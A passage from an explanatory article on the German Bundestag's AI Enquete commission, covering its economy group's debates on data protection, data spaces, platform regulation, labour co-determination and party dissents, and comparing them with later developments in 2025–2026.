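One was uniform criteria for the supervisory authorities. Germany has separate, independent authorities for the federal government and the states, so two of them can judge the same AI system differently. The other was model documents for each sector. The five machine builders could use a standard text to explain which data they collect and how they remove names, instead of each paying a lawyer to write one. Such a text would matter even for machine data, because failure records may show who was operating the machine. Under the GDPR, pooling these records can also count as a new purpose that needs its own justification.

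The full commission wanted to keep the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, and to clear up doubts through codes of conduct and certification. It suggested evaluating such voluntary commitments after five years and replacing them with legal rules if necessary. It also wanted to examine whether deliberately identifying people in anonymised data should become a crime.

Six years later, the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz asks for much more, including considerably simpler data protection rules and a single responsible authority in Germany. The Enquete group had wanted the existing authorities to apply the same criteria, which would not change who is responsible. A single authority faces constitutional limits, and the commission's academic team concedes that each state would still have to supervise its own public bodies. The commission also wants regulators to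 focus mainly on what an AI system produces and be less strict about the data that goes into it. This could make training easier, but people might learn that their data had been misused only after the harm had occurred.

The European Commission took up part of this debate in November 2025 with its Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. Data without names would no longer count as personal for a recipient who could not realistically identify the people concerned. The package would also clarify that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for processing personal data. The academic team of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz considers these changes a first step that falls short of the simplification that commission wants. The package would also make registration voluntary for data trustees and move the rules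 on them from the Data Governance Act into the Data Act.

On the same day, the European Commission published *Strategie für eine Datenunion* (2025), in which it again argued that the EU needs large amounts of high-quality data to build strong AI models, so the starting point of the debate has hardly changed since 2019.

### Data spaces and trustees in 2026

The GAIA-X association mainly develops common rules and specifications for other companies' services, and GAIA-X did not become a European alternative to the large American cloud providers. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2025, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70 percent. GAIA-X was never a single cloud company, so these figures don't measure its success, but the dependence it was meant to reduce has grown. The academic team of the Kommission Wettbewerb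 & Künstliche Intelligenz concludes from GAIA-X that good standards and legal compliance do not guarantee that companies will join.

Smaller data spaces are more encouraging. The Mobility Data Space, which the transport ministry funds, uses International Data Spaces technology to connect data on weather, traffic, roadworks and vehicle locations. Transport companies can use it to choose better routes, and AI can help predict traffic jams. Claudia Nemat, a technology investor and member of the 2026 commission, considers Catena-X, the car industry's data space, a success. But the Enquete group most wanted to help SMEs, and the International Data Spaces Association itself estimates that complexity and cost effectively exclude 95 percent of them from data spaces.

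Trustees have found a clearer role in research than in industry. The Austrian Micro Data Center brings together data from public authorities, official statistics and publicly funded research, and gives approved users access. In Germany, publicly funded projects have tested trustee models for both research and business, and one of the practical questions is who should pay for the service. The academic team of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz says that connectors do the trustee's job in industrial data spaces. Connectors do control access, but using one does not settle whether a group of competitors may lawfully combine its data.

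The 2026 commission's recommendations on data spaces continue much of what the group proposed, including support for International Data Spaces standards and easier access for SMEs, but they put more pressure on companies. Anyone who wants to benefit from a data space should have to contribute data, and the state could make public funding conditional on such contributions. The funding condition resembles the duty on public contractors that the Enquete group had discussed. The academic team sees no legal problem with requiring participants to contribute, because companies can stay out of the data space. It wants any funding condition to require a close connection between the funding and the data, because the duty would interfere with companies' freedom to run their business.

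The state should also set an example by supplying large amounts of its own data for European companies to use commercially. The Enquete group had asked for this too, but the 2026 commission expects more from public data, because companies have a reason to join a data space that already contains useful data.

### Platforms in 2026

The Digital Markets Act imposes rules on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses need to reach customers. The European Commission has designated seven companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The Bundeskartellamt has also placed these five under section 19a. The gatekeeper rules apply automatically after designation, whereas under section 19a the Bundeskartellamt has to issue a separate order for each practice it wants to stop. But section 19a covers the whole company, so the Bundeskartellamt could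 already use it against an AI service. By April 2026, it had not made targeted use of section 19a to open up competition in AI.

One EU case concerns the advantage that the Enquete commission described. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share certain search data with competitors, including data on queries and clicks. The European Commission objected that Google did not offer this data to competing AI chatbots, and opened a proceeding to specify what Google must do. If the proceeding succeeds, rivals will get platform data that they could not have produced by pooling their own.

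Enforcement is slow, though. The European Commission is supposed to aim for a decision within 12 months when it investigates a gatekeeper for breaking the rules. By April 2026 it had closed three such cases after about 13 months each, but two against Alphabet had been open for more than 25 months. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz wants the German government to press for faster decisions. It also wants the EU to add AI applications to the services the act covers, and to designate gatekeepers among cloud providers.

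The commission's members include managers from SAP, Siemens, Deutsche Telekom and the cloud provider Schwarz Digits, but nobody from a designated gatekeeper. Some of these companies would benefit from stricter rules for their American competitors. The T-Systems recommendations on chips, budgets and access to infrastructure match the commission's principles, but they aren't independent support for them because the head of T-Systems was a member.

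In 2020 the Enquete commission attributed the platforms' advantage mainly to their data. The academic team now finds concentration at almost every level of AI, from chips (where Nvidia has more than 80 percent of the market for graphics processors) to cloud services, models and apps. Sharing data addresses only one of these levels, and an open data space could strengthen the gatekeepers if they were allowed to combine its data with their own. The Data Act bars gatekeepers from receiving data through its new access rights, and the commission wants to keep such unequal rules so that gatekeepers cannot use data spaces to get around them.

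## Where did the parties disagree?

The parties disagreed mainly about what AI policy was for and how strict its rules should be, and less about measures such as venture capital or advice for SMEs. In the Bundestag debate on the final report on 5 November 2020, Petra Sitte of the Left said the potential for conflict was especially high in the project groups on work and the economy (*Stenografischer Bericht*, 2020). Her party was the only one to abstain on the report, according to Hoffmann's article *Nicht besonders clever* (2020) in the weekly Jungle World. The AfD approved the report, though its speaker Peter Felser called it the lowest common denominator of all the parties.

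### Should the state fund all AI?

The majority of the economy group wanted strong public funding for AI. A minority held that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good, not AI as such. The group recorded this view in a footnote to the Bundestag's interim summary without naming the members who held it. The Left and the Greens made similar arguments elsewhere. Sitte told parliament that the Left had repeatedly had to press for the common good. In their 2020 question about the interim recommendations, the Greens urged the government to act quickly and prevent faits accomplis that might run against the common good.

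Sitte argued that AI would deepen existing social conflicts unless politicians steered it. She accused the majority of "Standortlogik", treating policy as a contest between countries for business. In a press release that Hoffmann quotes, she complained that the commission had defined Europe's development only in competition with the United States and China. This criticism fits the economy group's funding recommendations better than its goals for 2030, which include shorter working hours and less inequality.

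The majority answered that good principles need an industry to support them. The group wrote in the Bundestag's interim summary that a pioneer in ethics had little chance of success without technical skills, solid infrastructure and business models that can grow. Danyal Bayaz, the Greens' full member of the group, made nearly the same point in parliament, saying that anyone who wanted to be a champion in the ethics of AI also had to be a champion in using it.

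A funding rule based on the common good would also have to define it. Officials could apply such a rule fairly easily to a finished product, such as a system that detects tumours, but much less easily to basic research, because a better training method can be equally useful to a hospital and an advertising company. The full commission partly conceded to the minority by reserving the moonshot projects for socially useful aims, but this did not restrict any other funding.

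### Is AI an "empty shell"?

The group also disagreed on whether AI systems are value-neutral, an "empty shell" (leere Hülle) that people can fill with good or bad purposes. If they are, lawmakers can concentrate on what users do with them; otherwise, lawmakers also have to look at how developers build and train them.

The group did not record who took which side, but two speeches in the Bundestag debate show the arguments. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP described AI as a tool and criticised repeated attempts to hand social problems over to a technology that could not solve them. Sitte disputed the idea that more data automatically brings better results. She said that people pursue interests when they program and use AI, and that faulty algorithms or one-sided data lead to questionable results.

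The metaphor of the empty shell fits an untrained system better than the trained one a company buys. Suppose a company has rarely hired women for technical posts and uses its past decisions to train a system that sorts job applications. The system may then rank women lower even if nobody in the company wants this. It is still a tool, but its ranking reflects the company's earlier choices.

The full commission's text contains elements of both views. In a passage from the ethics chapter, reprinted by Schröder and Röspel, the members wrote that technology always contains the values of its developers, especially those of the people who train learning systems. In the Bundestag's English summary, they called AI "a powerful tool, but ultimately just a tool". The two statements are compatible, but they leave open who should check AI systems. The SPD wanted an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the organisations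 that inspect German cars, to prevent software from discriminating in decisions about matters such as loans and job applications. Hoffmann reports that the commission could not agree on this proposal.

### Does data protection hold companies back?

In the Bundestag's interim summary, the majority listed obstacles to collecting and processing personal data among the key problems for German and European AI. It also listed the dense regulation of media and telecommunications services. In a footnote, the SPD and the Greens rejected only the first point, writing that they did not consider the protection of personal data an obstacle.

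The CDU/CSU and the FDP together held only six of the group's thirteen full seats, so if the members followed party lines, the passage also needed support from the AfD or the Left.

The parties disagreed in particular about two principles of the GDPR. *Data minimisation* means that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. *Purpose limitation* means that it must specify this purpose when it collects the data and may not later use them for an incompatible one. Both principles are awkward for machine learning, because developers often have to try data out to learn whether they improve a system, and they like to reuse data collected for another purpose.

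Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU wanted to move from data minimisation to "Datensorgfalt", the careful handling of data. In the Bundestag debate she argued that data pools and trustees could supply the data for AI while the law still protected personal rights. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD answered that the GDPR "protects people", not data. She was astonished by proposals in some dissenting opinions to delete purpose limitation or data minimisation, and she pointed to the regulation's worldwide recognition. Anna Christmann of the Greens saw European data protection as an opportunity to develop trustworthy AI, especially in medicine.

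None of them gave an example of a company that had abandoned or completed an AI project because of these rules, so the debate did little to settle what effect the rules have. The effect also depends on the type of company. A manufacturer that trains a system on vibration data has far fewer problems with the GDPR than an insurer that analyses its customers. Bayaz raised a different problem, the poor quality of public data. He said that insolvency figures were more than six months old and that the latest tax data sometimes dated from 2014.

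AI that works with small amounts of data could also avoid part of the dispute. In motions from 2018, which a Bundestag committee report summarises, the AfD wanted to direct more research funding to such AI, expressly to avoid legal hurdles. The FDP also wanted to promote "data-poor AI". These methods reduce the need for personal data, but they cannot replace large data collections for every task.

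At the end of its work, the full commission recommended keeping the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, and this time the CDU/CSU dissented. The Bundestag's English summary lists eight members of parliament and six experts as signatories of the dissent. They include four of the five people who represented the CDU/CSU in the economy group: Ronja Kemmer, Hansjörg Durz, Jan Metzler and the expert Wolfgang Ecker. The dissent concerns the summary's chapter on data and the legal recommendations in the general report. Schön told parliament that the signatories were arguing for an approach to data that is open to innovation.

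### Rules before or after the harm

The FDP objected to *ex-ante regulation*, meaning rules that developers must meet before anyone has shown that a system causes harm. In the Bundestag debate, Brandenburg said this was one of the points on which his party had submitted a dissenting opinion. He argued that AI was not yet widespread enough in Germany for citizens to judge it from experience. He also said that Germany was behind in many areas, and compared it to the last runner in a race demanding a speed limit for the others.

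The Greens had taken the opposite view in a motion two years earlier (Bundestag, 2018), in which they called a consistent legal framework a precondition for using AI rather than a brake on it. René Röspel of the SPD invoked the precautionary principle and wanted graded risk management, with regulation where it made sense. Brandenburg's comparison has a weakness, because EU rules also apply to American and Chinese suppliers that sell in Europe. But compliance costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, so the rules could still slow down the companies he was worried about.

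The CDU/CSU and the SPD both wanted the rules for AI to depend on its use, but they disagreed on whether to sort uses into fixed levels in advance. Schön (CDU/CSU) opposed fine-grained risk classes and wanted to regulate AI according to the context in which people use it. Korkmaz-Emre presented a dissent in which the SPD called for several levels of regulation, depending on the risk to individuals and society. She said an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon need different treatment. She wanted lawmakers to find the right level step by step, starting by requiring users of algorithmic systems to disclose them.

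In the recommendations that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the full commission wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications rather than treat all AI as suspect. It mentioned certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments as possible instruments.

### Productivity or inequality

The economy group had found studies supporting both the hope for productivity and the fear of inequality, but no reliable forecasts. Better forecasts would have settled only part of the argument. In the Bundestag debate, Röspel of the SPD gave the example of robots replacing ten forklift drivers while twenty new jobs appear elsewhere. Total employment rises by ten, but the SPD was concerned about what happens to the ten drivers, and Röspel wanted training and support for them. Marc Jongen of the AfD considered the loss of millions of jobs inevitable and wanted tax relief and less bureaucracy for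 AI start-ups to help create at least as many new ones in Germany. Daniela Kluckert of the FDP pointed to the printing press and argued that technical progress had always driven society forward. That may well be true over centuries, but it doesn't address the problem of older workers who lose their jobs.

Sitte feared that the usual pursuit of growth would increase inequalities of power and wealth. The SPD put its position more mildly after the interim results. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), Röspel wanted policy to ensure that social progress follows technological progress.

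The members did agree that they knew too little about how AI affects the labour market. According to the Bundestag's English summary, the full commission wanted special funding programmes to record these effects, in addition to the work of the government's AI Observatory. It also wanted companies to use productivity gains for business models that secure and expand employment, and to give machines the monotonous or dangerous tasks first.

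### What the labour side achieved

The labour side's most important success was the call to update co-determination (Mitbestimmung) in the economy chapter (p. 188). Co-determination here means the rights of works councils, which employees elect to represent them in a company. A German employer already needed the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

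A learning system makes this right harder to use. For example, a works council might approve software that distributes orders among warehouse workers, and a year later the developer might retrain it on new data. The software could then set a faster pace or reveal more about each worker, even though the company has bought nothing new. The full commission therefore wanted co-determination to cover the whole process of developing, using and further developing a system. It also wanted works councils to have effective influence on the amount of work, its organisation and the training that AI makes necessary, according to a passage in the Bundestag's English summary taken from the work group's chapter.

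The commission spoke of "evolving" the balance between employees' rights and property rights, which leaves open how far lawmakers should shift it. A law of June 2021 made it easier for works councils to bring in an outside expert when they have to assess AI. The expert's advice helps them understand a system, but it is much less than the continuous influence the commission described.

Lothar Schröder, the SPD's expert in the economy group, compared the whole final report with 21 demands of his union, ver.di. In the collection by Schröder and Röspel, he used the colours of a traffic light:

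| Rating | Number | Examples of demands |
|---|---|---|
| Green (agreement) | 15 | early involvement of employees, support for works councils, clear labelling of chatbots |
| Yellow (partial agreement) | 4 | a legal right to lifelong training, a special data protection law for employees |
| Red (no agreement) | 2 | state-funded part-time work for training, protection of whistleblowers |

Many of the green demands are principles that few people would oppose, for instance that AI should make work easier, so the union's success may be smaller than it looks. Most of the yellow and red demands would require a new law or public money. For example, ver.di wanted platform companies to pay social insurance contributions. The commission recommended that a new expert body examine whether vulnerable platform workers need cover, which Schröder rated yellow.

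He had also helped to write the report he was rating, and some of his ratings are generous. He gave a green rating to the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, but Sitte told the Bundestag that the commission's word "Ächtung" (roughly, international condemnation) was much too vague and that the Left wanted an immediate ban. He also gave a green rating to the demand that AI must create more jobs than it destroys, although nobody can guarantee that outcome, even with a commission's support.

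### The other dissenting opinions

The Left's dissent on "Business and Work" concerns the summary chapter that combines the main recommendations of the economy and work groups. Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo signed the dissent, according to the Bundestag's English summary. Tatti was the Left's full member in the economy group, and Butollo was its deputy member.

Other parties described their dissents in the Bundestag debate without linking them to the economy chapter. The Greens had demanded clear rules for how AI distributes information and disinformation on social media. Felser said the AfD had added several opinions of its own, but he did not say what each contained. He said the party's priorities were European hardware and software, free speech, education, and the protection of SMEs from large international technology companies.

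Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU complained that the Left and the AfD had contributed substantially to more than 90 pages of dissents, which he said did not do justice to the effort to find compromises. Tatti interjected that her party did not have to agree with him on everything. Kluckert accused the AfD of not writing a single line in the project group she had chaired.

### Motions in parliament

In autumn 2018, before the economy group first met, the AfD, the FDP and the Greens each presented a motion with ideas for the government's AI strategy. On 12 December 2018, the Bundestag's research committee recommended rejecting all three.

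| Motion by | In favour | Abstained | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | AfD | FDP | CDU/CSU, SPD, Left, Greens |
| FDP | FDP | AfD, Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, Left |
| Greens | Greens, Left | FDP | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD |

The parties differed less in their proposals than in their votes. The AfD wanted more support for SMEs and a competition law that would stop companies from using data to keep new rivals out. The FDP asked for public venture capital funds, an information campaign, measurable targets and AI laboratories where SMEs could experiment under few rules. The governing parties rejected these motions but later voted for similar ideas in the economy group's recommendations.

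The parties disagreed more about the role of the state and of Europe. The Greens criticised the government's plans as too national and wanted closer cooperation with France. The FDP agreed with much of the Greens' motion but thought it gave the state too large a role. It also wanted a digital ministry to take over responsibilities that several ministries shared. The AfD wanted to oblige the government to take account of the Enquete commission's work as it progressed.

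In a separate motion, the AfD called for a central AI campus that would bring together research, business and suitable civil society institutions. It argued that Germany lacked a coherent plan and would otherwise fall behind. Jongen compared the idea to a German MIT. The Bundestag committee recommended rejecting the motion, with every other party voting against the AfD.
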